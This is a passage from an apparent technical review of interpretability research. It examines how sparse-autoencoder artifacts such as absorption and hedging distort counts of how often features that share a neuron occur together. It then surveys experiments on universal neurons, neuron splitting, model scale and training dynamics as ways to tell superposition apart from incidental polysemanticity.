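With one latent for B and one for C, the SAE misses A on 6% of inputs, so the expected error is 0.06. With one latent for "A and B together" and another for "B without A", it misses only C alone and A alone, and the error is 0.03. In the data, the co-occurrence ratio of A and B is 0.05/(0.06 × 0.10), or about 8. The two latents never fire together, so their ratio is 0. Both contain the direction of B, so they share B's neurons. A researcher would record two mutually exclusive features on the same neuron, although A and B appear together about eight times as often as chance would predict.

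SAEs trained on language models have a related problem called absorption. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent that seems to represent US cities but doesn't fire for New York or Detroit, because each of those cities has its own latent that fires instead. If US cities account for one token in a thousand, the true ratio between "New York" and "US city" is 1,000, the highest possible for a feature that common, but the measured ratio is 0 because the two latents don't fire together.

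Absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider. Narrow SAEs have the opposite problem, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two features at right angles. When the second feature appeared only with the first, the latent's component along the second was about a quarter as large as its component along the first. When the second feature appeared less often with the first than without it, the latent's component along the second was negative.

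Hedging affects how we decide which features share a neuron, the other half of the measurement. A latent that contains part of another feature has false weights on that feature's neurons, so it seems to share them with the other features they represent. This could raise or lower the measured ratio, depending on what those features are. To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and checked whether the existing latents lost components of the new ones. The effect shrank as SAEs got wider but was still present at 65,536 latents.

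Chanin and colleagues attribute merging to correlation, and in their experiment independent features did not mix. Mencattini and colleagues argue that merging depends on the features' joint probability, whether or not they are correlated. The SAE's bias may explain the difference. In the experiment with independent features, the bias took on the average value of the feature that had no latent, so adding that feature to the other feature's latent had no benefit. Mencattini and colleagues' theory sets all biases to zero. The dispute matters little for rare features, because two rare features that often appear together must also be correlated.

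### How the choice of SAE affects the count

The number of latents that can be active at once also affects the result. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), SAEs mix correlated and anti-correlated features when this number is too low or too high. In its toy models, the latents' directions overlapped least when the number matched the true number of active features. Researchers can therefore choose the number by measuring overlap, but this method is less suited to studying superposition, because the features of a real network may themselves overlap.

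Some SAE designs come close to building in the predicted pattern. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes an SAE that selects latents one at a time, subtracting what each one explains before selecting the next. If two latents are closely aligned, selecting one leaves little for the other to explain, so the two rarely fire on the same input. The paper presents this as an advantage, since the SAE can keep similar directions without interference. But a researcher using this SAE would find that overlapping latents rarely fire together, whatever the network had learned. Standard SAEs instead push latents towards right angles, as Costa and Tolooshams also found for the simplest design.

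Retraining an SAE can change the list of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared nine SAEs that differed only in their random seeds and found that about 35% of the latents in one had no match in any of the others. Keeping only latents that recur would make the list more stable, but it would also drop many that fired more often than the ones shared by all nine.

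The features an SAE finds also depend on its width. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and found that 657 latents in the larger one were unlike any in the smaller one. Whether two latents count as a match also depends on the measure, as *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out. Their directions may be similar even if their activity, effects on the output or descriptions differ.

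SAEs probably don't miss features at random. Shi and colleagues describe a test with 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Two SAE designs explained 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of which belonged to the most frequent features. Superposition should be most common among rare features, so a count based on SAE latents would mostly cover the features where the theory predicts the least superposition.

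Researchers also cannot simply pick the SAE with the best automated descriptions. Mencattini and colleagues reasoned that an SAE with fewer active latents and a lower error should be more polysemantic than one with more active latents and a higher error. They compared pairs of SAEs for a Gemma model, and in one family of designs the description scores gave the opposite order in 89% of cases. The test is not decisive, because the underlying theorem concerns the best possible SAE under each limit, and real SAEs may fall short of that. But the result gives no support for using the scores to decide which latents are single features.

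### Controls for a co-occurrence count

The most useful precaution would be to count features in the text rather than active latents. Researchers could use latents to suggest candidate features, then define each one as a property of the text and have people or a language model label it in a fresh sample. The label "US city" applies to New York even when the latent for US cities is inactive. To find the neurons that respond to each feature, researchers could compare activations on text with and without it, using examples in which it varies independently of the features it usually occurs with. They would need a separate sample of ordinary text to measure the co-occurrence ratio.

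Features that share a word should also be tested with synonyms. If a neuron responds to both meanings of "bank" but not to "lender" or "riverside", the evidence favors one feature, the word itself. If it also responds to the synonyms, the two meanings are more likely to be separate features. People who judge whether a neuron's examples form a pattern should also see examples from random directions and sets of random sentences, without knowing which are which. The examples should come from several datasets and from the full range of activations.

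Running the whole procedure on a model with random weights would show how much of the result comes from the text and the method. Features in such a model share neurons only by chance, so pairs that share a neuron should have about the same ratios as similar pairs that do not. If their ratios are lower, the procedure is biased. But a random model's latents are simpler than a trained model's, so this test may not reveal every bias that affects the trained model.

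Artificial activations would give a stricter test of an SAE-based count. Researchers could take the co-occurrence statistics of labeled features in real text, assign the features to neurons at random and train an SAE on the resulting activations. Because the assignment is random, any shortage of high co-occurrence ratios among latents that share a neuron would be an error, and its size would be known. In a second set of activations, researchers could put features that often co-occur on separate neurons, to check that the procedure detects the separation. Both tests would need several SAE designs, widths, sparsity settings and random seeds, since a result that appears with only one configuration may reflect the SAE more than the network.

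## Comparisons across models, widths and training runs

A co-occurrence count describes one trained network. Researchers can also train a second network from a different seed, give a network more neurons, or track a network through training. Superposition and incidental polysemanticity predict different results in each case, at least in their simplest forms.

### Which neurons recur under a new random seed

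Elhage and colleagues asked whether different networks would group the same features on a neuron. Their toy models suggested that correlations in the data would make some groupings recur. If features instead share neurons by chance, retraining with a new random seed should produce almost entirely new pairs.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most over 100 million tokens. Because the best of so many candidates will correlate fairly well by chance, they subtracted the best correlation they found after multiplying the other model's activations by a random matrix. They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged across the other models, was more than 0.5.

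In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons met this standard, or 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. A universal neuron's best match in the most similar model differed from its best match in the least similar model by only about 0.1 on average. This consistency suggests that these neurons' roles result from the data and the task rather than from chance.

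Only 1% to 5% of GPT-2 neurons are universal, meaning that they recur across training runs, and those that do usually have one clear meaning. This low share is a problem for the simplest incidental account, in which only some pairs of features share a neuron by chance. In a wide layer of Lecomte and colleagues' toy model, most features end up with a neuron of their own, and such neurons would recur in nearly every run. If a GPT-2 layer were like this, far more of its neurons should be universal.

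The other neurons also seem to mix far more than two features. Before the nonlinearity, their values usually have a kurtosis of about 3, like a normal distribution. If a neuron adds up n independent features with equal variance and kurtosis k, its own kurtosis is

3 + (k − 3)/n

In the earlier example from Scherlis and colleagues' model, a feature present on 1% of inputs had a kurtosis, k, of 180. The sum of two such features has a kurtosis of 91.5, and it takes about 350 of them to bring the value down to 3.5. It would take fewer if the features were more common, but a neuron that responds to only two or three sparse features would not have a kurtosis that low.

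When neurons mix this many features, the correlation between whole neurons is a poor test of whether the same groupings recur. Suppose two neurons each respond equally to 100 independent features and share 20 of them. Their correlation is 0.2, so they would not count as universal. But if the layer represents 10,000 features, two random groups of 100 would share one feature on average. Particular pairs of features could therefore appear together in a neuron much more often than chance without the neurons counting as universal.

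### Overlapping features in two models

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of features instead of whole neurons. They used existing SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, for every layer of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M. They measured the interference between two latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. To compare meanings, they had GPT-4o-mini describe each latent, embedded the descriptions, and computed the cosine similarity of the embeddings.

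The researchers then looked for pairs that overlapped in both models although their meanings seemed unrelated. A pair qualified if its interference was above 0.4, the similarity between its two meanings was below 0.2, and its similarity to its counterpart in the other model was above 0.5. They found 459,229 such pairs. One recurring combination was locations with data types in programming languages.

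Gong and colleagues write in a summary that superposition in large language models is "NOT random", and they present the result as a challenge to the incidental account. Effects based on the shared pairs also transferred to larger Llama and Gemma models for some types of feature, such as locations, but not clearly for several others.

Random initialization can't coordinate the overlaps in two separately trained models, so finding far more shared pairs than expected by chance would be strong evidence that something else shapes the overlaps. But the paper's main text doesn't give the number expected by chance. One SAE alone has about 537 million possible pairs of latents, and many latents have similar descriptions. If each latent resembles 20 latents in the other model, for example, each pair has 400 possible counterparts. If 0.5% of pairs in the other model overlap strongly, independently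 of the first model, about 87% of the first model's overlapping pairs would have at least one overlapping counterpart. Shuffling the descriptions among one model's latents and repeating the count would provide a baseline.

If the excess is real, a hidden relation between the features may explain some of it. Gong and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini to look for less obvious links, such as cause and effect or a common theme. At least one of the models found a plausible link in 27.7% of the pairs. In a second test, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini 3,800 of these pairs, each alongside a pair with equally dissimilar descriptions but much less interference, and asked which pair was more related. It chose the pair with more interference 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

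The two results agree fairly well. If GPT-5-mini always chose the high-interference pair when that pair had a recognizable link and otherwise guessed at random, a score of 64.3% would imply a link in about 29% of cases. Most of the pairs remain unexplained, though the language models may have missed some links.

A hidden link could also mean that the features often appear together. For one pair that both models rated as unrelated, Gong and colleagues suggest that mentions of Beethoven may accompany expressions of frustration or suffering because he went deaf. If so, the overlap would be constructive interference, the opposite of sharing between features that rarely co-occur. Features with unrelated meanings can still often appear in the same text, and neither test measures how often they do.

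The SAEs and their descriptions may also create shared pairs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* reports that 18% to 36% of the latents active for ambiguous words respond about equally to both meanings. The share hardly changed when a GPT-2 SAE had four times as many latents. If a latent for the word "bank" were described as being about finance, its overlap with a latent for rivers would seem to connect unrelated features, even though a shared word explains it. Both models read the same ambiguous words, so the same false pair could appear in each.

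Gong and colleagues checked the descriptions in one layer of Pythia-70M with a second language model and obtained similar results. This makes an error specific to one describer less likely, but the same examples could mislead both describers. Shi and colleagues review theoretical results showing that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the true feature directions. Repeating the comparison on random-weight versions of both models would test for such artifacts.

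The remaining possibility is that the data favor certain groupings, as Elhage and colleagues argued. Researchers could test this by comparing the co-occurrence ratios of pairs that overlap in both models with those of equally frequent pairs that overlap in neither. The overlapping pairs would have fewer high ratios if filtering were at work, and more if constructive interference were. The test should also include negative overlaps, because Gong and colleagues' threshold of 0.4 excludes antipodal pairs.

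### Splitting neurons without adding weights

If a shortage of neurons causes harmful mixing, adding neurons should reduce errors, especially in the narrowest networks. In Lecomte and colleagues' model, the collisions that remain cause no errors, so separating the colliding features should not change accuracy.

A wider network normally has more weights too, and these alone could improve its accuracy. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, therefore kept the number of nonzero weights fixed. They trained a small network, replaced each neuron with two or four copies, and divided the neuron's inputs among the copies without overlap. The copies needed extra output weights, so the researchers removed the smallest weights to restore the original total. They then trained the split network and the original for the same length of time.

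In the main task, the network receives a list of true and false values and outputs whether at least one clause holds. Each clause is a feature and holds when its four inputs are all true. No input belongs to two clauses. An informed split keeps all four inputs of a clause on the same copy, while a random split assigns inputs without regard to clauses.

Kong and colleagues also tested image classifiers, whose features they did not know. For these classifiers, the informed split kept together inputs that the trained weights treated similarly. The table gives some of their results. CLIP embeddings are the vectors that CLIP produces from images, and the network in the last row was trained directly on the images.

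| Task | Neurons before splitting | Accuracy without splitting | Informed split | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight clauses | 8 | 78.7% | 99.4% | 88.7% |
| Eight clauses, with a learned embedding of the inputs | 32 | 91.6% | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| Clothing images (FashionMNIST) | 4 | 78.6% | 83.7% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP embeddings | 8 | 57.8% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP embeddings | 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.3% |
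| CIFAR-100, learned directly from images | 8 | 1.0% | 42.3% | 14.9% |

Splitting also reduced measured polysemanticity. For eight neurons and eight clauses, the total capacity of the features, as Scherlis and colleagues define it, rose from 3.9 to 7.0 with informed splits and 6.8 with random ones. The average cosine similarity between neurons' weights fell from 0.29 to 0.15 and 0.17, respectively.

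Part of this improvement follows from the procedure itself. Total capacity can't exceed the number of neurons, so adding neurons raises the limit. Two copies of the same neuron have no inputs in common, so their similarity is zero. Randomly splitting each neuron's inputs between two copies also roughly halves the similarity between copies of different neurons, before any further training. The gain in accuracy is therefore better evidence that the mixing was harmful than the changes in capacity and similarity are.

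The gains were largest when there were few neurons, as expected under superposition. On CLIP embeddings of CIFAR-100, random splitting added about 8 percentage points with 8 neurons and 0.1 with 128. Splitting also helped more when there were more classes. With 25 neurons, it added 0.15 points for 40 classes and 0.93 for 100.

A shortage of neurons doesn't explain the first row of the table, however. True inputs have values between 3 and 3.5, and false ones between 0 and 0.5. Four true inputs add up to at least 12, while three true inputs and a false one add up to at most 11. A neuron that adds a clause's four inputs, subtracts 11 and applies a ReLU detects the clause perfectly. Eight such neurons are enough for eight clauses, but training did not find this solution.

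Splitting also helped in the second row, where the network had four times as many neurons as clauses. These gains suggest that the path of training can leave features mixed even when there are neurons to spare, as Jermyn and colleagues found. The gains also don't fit the simplest model of incidental polysemanticity, because the mixing reduced accuracy.

### Whether the grouping matters

Random splits raised accuracy by 10 points, about half the gain from the informed split. This suggests that how many features share a neuron can matter more than which ones do. Accuracy rose even though a random split breaks up most of the clauses it is supposed to separate. When a neuron's 32 inputs are divided into random halves, a clause has only about a 10% chance of staying whole. With eight neurons, about 43% of clauses would not stay whole on any copy.

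For the image classifiers, equal results from random and informed splits are weaker evidence because, as Kong and colleagues acknowledge, they may not have identified the real features. In the last row of the table, the informed split did much better, but the original network performed at chance, so it is hard to say what features its neurons were mixing.

To measure how much separating the inputs contributed, Kong and colleagues ran a control in which the copies had equally few inputs but those inputs could overlap. With 8 neurons on CLIP embeddings of CIFAR-100, the control reached 64.8%, compared with 65.8% for the random split and 57.8% without splitting, so most of the gain came without separating the inputs. With 32 neurons, the control scored 76.0%, slightly below the unsplit network's 76.4%, while the random split reached 77.1%. Separating the inputs gave a small but fairly consistent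 advantage.

None of these experiments varied how often particular features appeared together. In the clause task, every pair of clauses is equally likely to hold on the same input, so no pairs stand out as ones to separate. The toy calculations also give little reason to prefer one pairing over another when features are rare and independent. A more relevant experiment would make some pairs of clauses hold together often, then compare splits that separate those pairs with splits that separate the same number of other pairs. If simultaneous interference is the main problem with sharing, separating the frequent pairs should help more.

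Splitting neurons could also help locate features. *DUNE* (2026) describes how to replace a polysemantic unit with one subunit per concept without changing the network's behavior. Each incoming connection goes to the concepts that depend on it most, or to all of them equally if none stands out. This resembles the proposal in *Incidental polysemanticity* to duplicate a neuron and let each copy take over one feature. Because *DUNE* aims to preserve behavior, a successful split does not show whether sharing the unit was harmful, but it could separate the concepts so that their co-occurrences can be counted.

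### Larger models

Comparisons between ordinary models of different sizes are less controlled, because a larger model can also learn more features. *Learning Towards Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier observations that monosemantic neurons become less common as models grow. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) predicts that neurons that recur across models, which it calls Rosetta neurons, become more selective relative to other neurons as models grow. Both can be true if a small group of neurons becomes more specialized while most do not.

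Both the superposition account and the incidental account allow polysemantic neurons to persist in larger models if the number of features grows too. By the incidental account's formula, n²/4m, doubling both the features (n) and the neurons (m) doubles the number of polysemantic neurons, so their share of the layer stays the same. Researchers therefore can't use a persistent share of polysemantic neurons to distinguish the accounts unless they know how the number of features changed.

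This comparison also depends on how a feature is defined. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if "mammal" is the feature and polysemantic if each species is a feature. A larger model that distinguishes more species could seem more polysemantic simply because its features are finer.

### When neurons become mixed

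At the start of training, the weights are random and a neuron responds slightly to almost everything. Both the incidental and superposition accounts therefore allow neurons to become more selective at first. In the incidental account, the starting weights then largely determine which features end up sharing a neuron. Superposition also allows a neuron to gain unrelated features late in training, when the network learns something new and has no unused neurons.

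Several studies have found increasing specialization. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracked the neurons that Pythia models use to make verbs agree with their subjects. The sets of neurons responsible for most of the effect generally shrank during training, though one of the sets in Pythia-1B grew again at the final checkpoint. From one checkpoint to the next, most neurons in the smaller set were also in the larger one.

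This resembles the winner-take-all dynamic, in which a feature gradually concentrates on fewer neurons. But polysemanticity is measured by the number of features per neuron, and a feature can concentrate on a few neurons whether or not those neurons also respond to other features.

*TopK Language Models* (2025) studied language models that keep only the largest activations in many of their layers, and measured the variety of tokens and meanings that activated each unit. The lowest values fell during training, so the most specialized units became more specialized. One unit came to respond selectively to "work" in nearly all layers. This result covers only the most selective units of an unusual design, and the other units could have remained polysemantic.

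Some neurons take on their roles early in training. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) found that "Wasserstein neurons", whose values are far from normally distributed, stood out within the first 25,000 training steps, or about 50 billion tokens, and changed less afterwards. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked five GPT-2 models with different seeds and found that universal neurons tended to persist from one checkpoint to the next.

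Other neurons may be less stable. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that a model's behavior settles while the neurons responsible for it continue to change. If the features on mixed neurons keep moving, the starting weights don't determine which features end up sharing a neuron, contrary to the simplest incidental model. But drift alone does not show that features are moving to neurons whose other features rarely co-occur with them.

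The order in which a model learns features also complicates the incidental account. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* used crosscoders, which learn one set of features for several snapshots of the same model. Most features began to form around a particular point in training, and more complex ones appeared later. By then, training had changed the random starting weights. A late feature could still land on an occupied neuron by chance, but that would happen when the feature forms, not at initialization.

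Researchers could use saved checkpoints to test directly whether early placement has a lasting effect. They would take pairs of features that share a neuron at the end of training and check whether each pair had the same strongest neuron when both features first became detectable. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, as in Pythia-70M, about one pair in 2,048 would match by chance. A rate of one in ten would be about 200 times higher and would show a lasting effect. To find out whether the early placement was due to chance, researchers would have to repeat the training with other seeds and compare the pairs' co-occurrence ratios with those of equally frequent features that started on different neurons.
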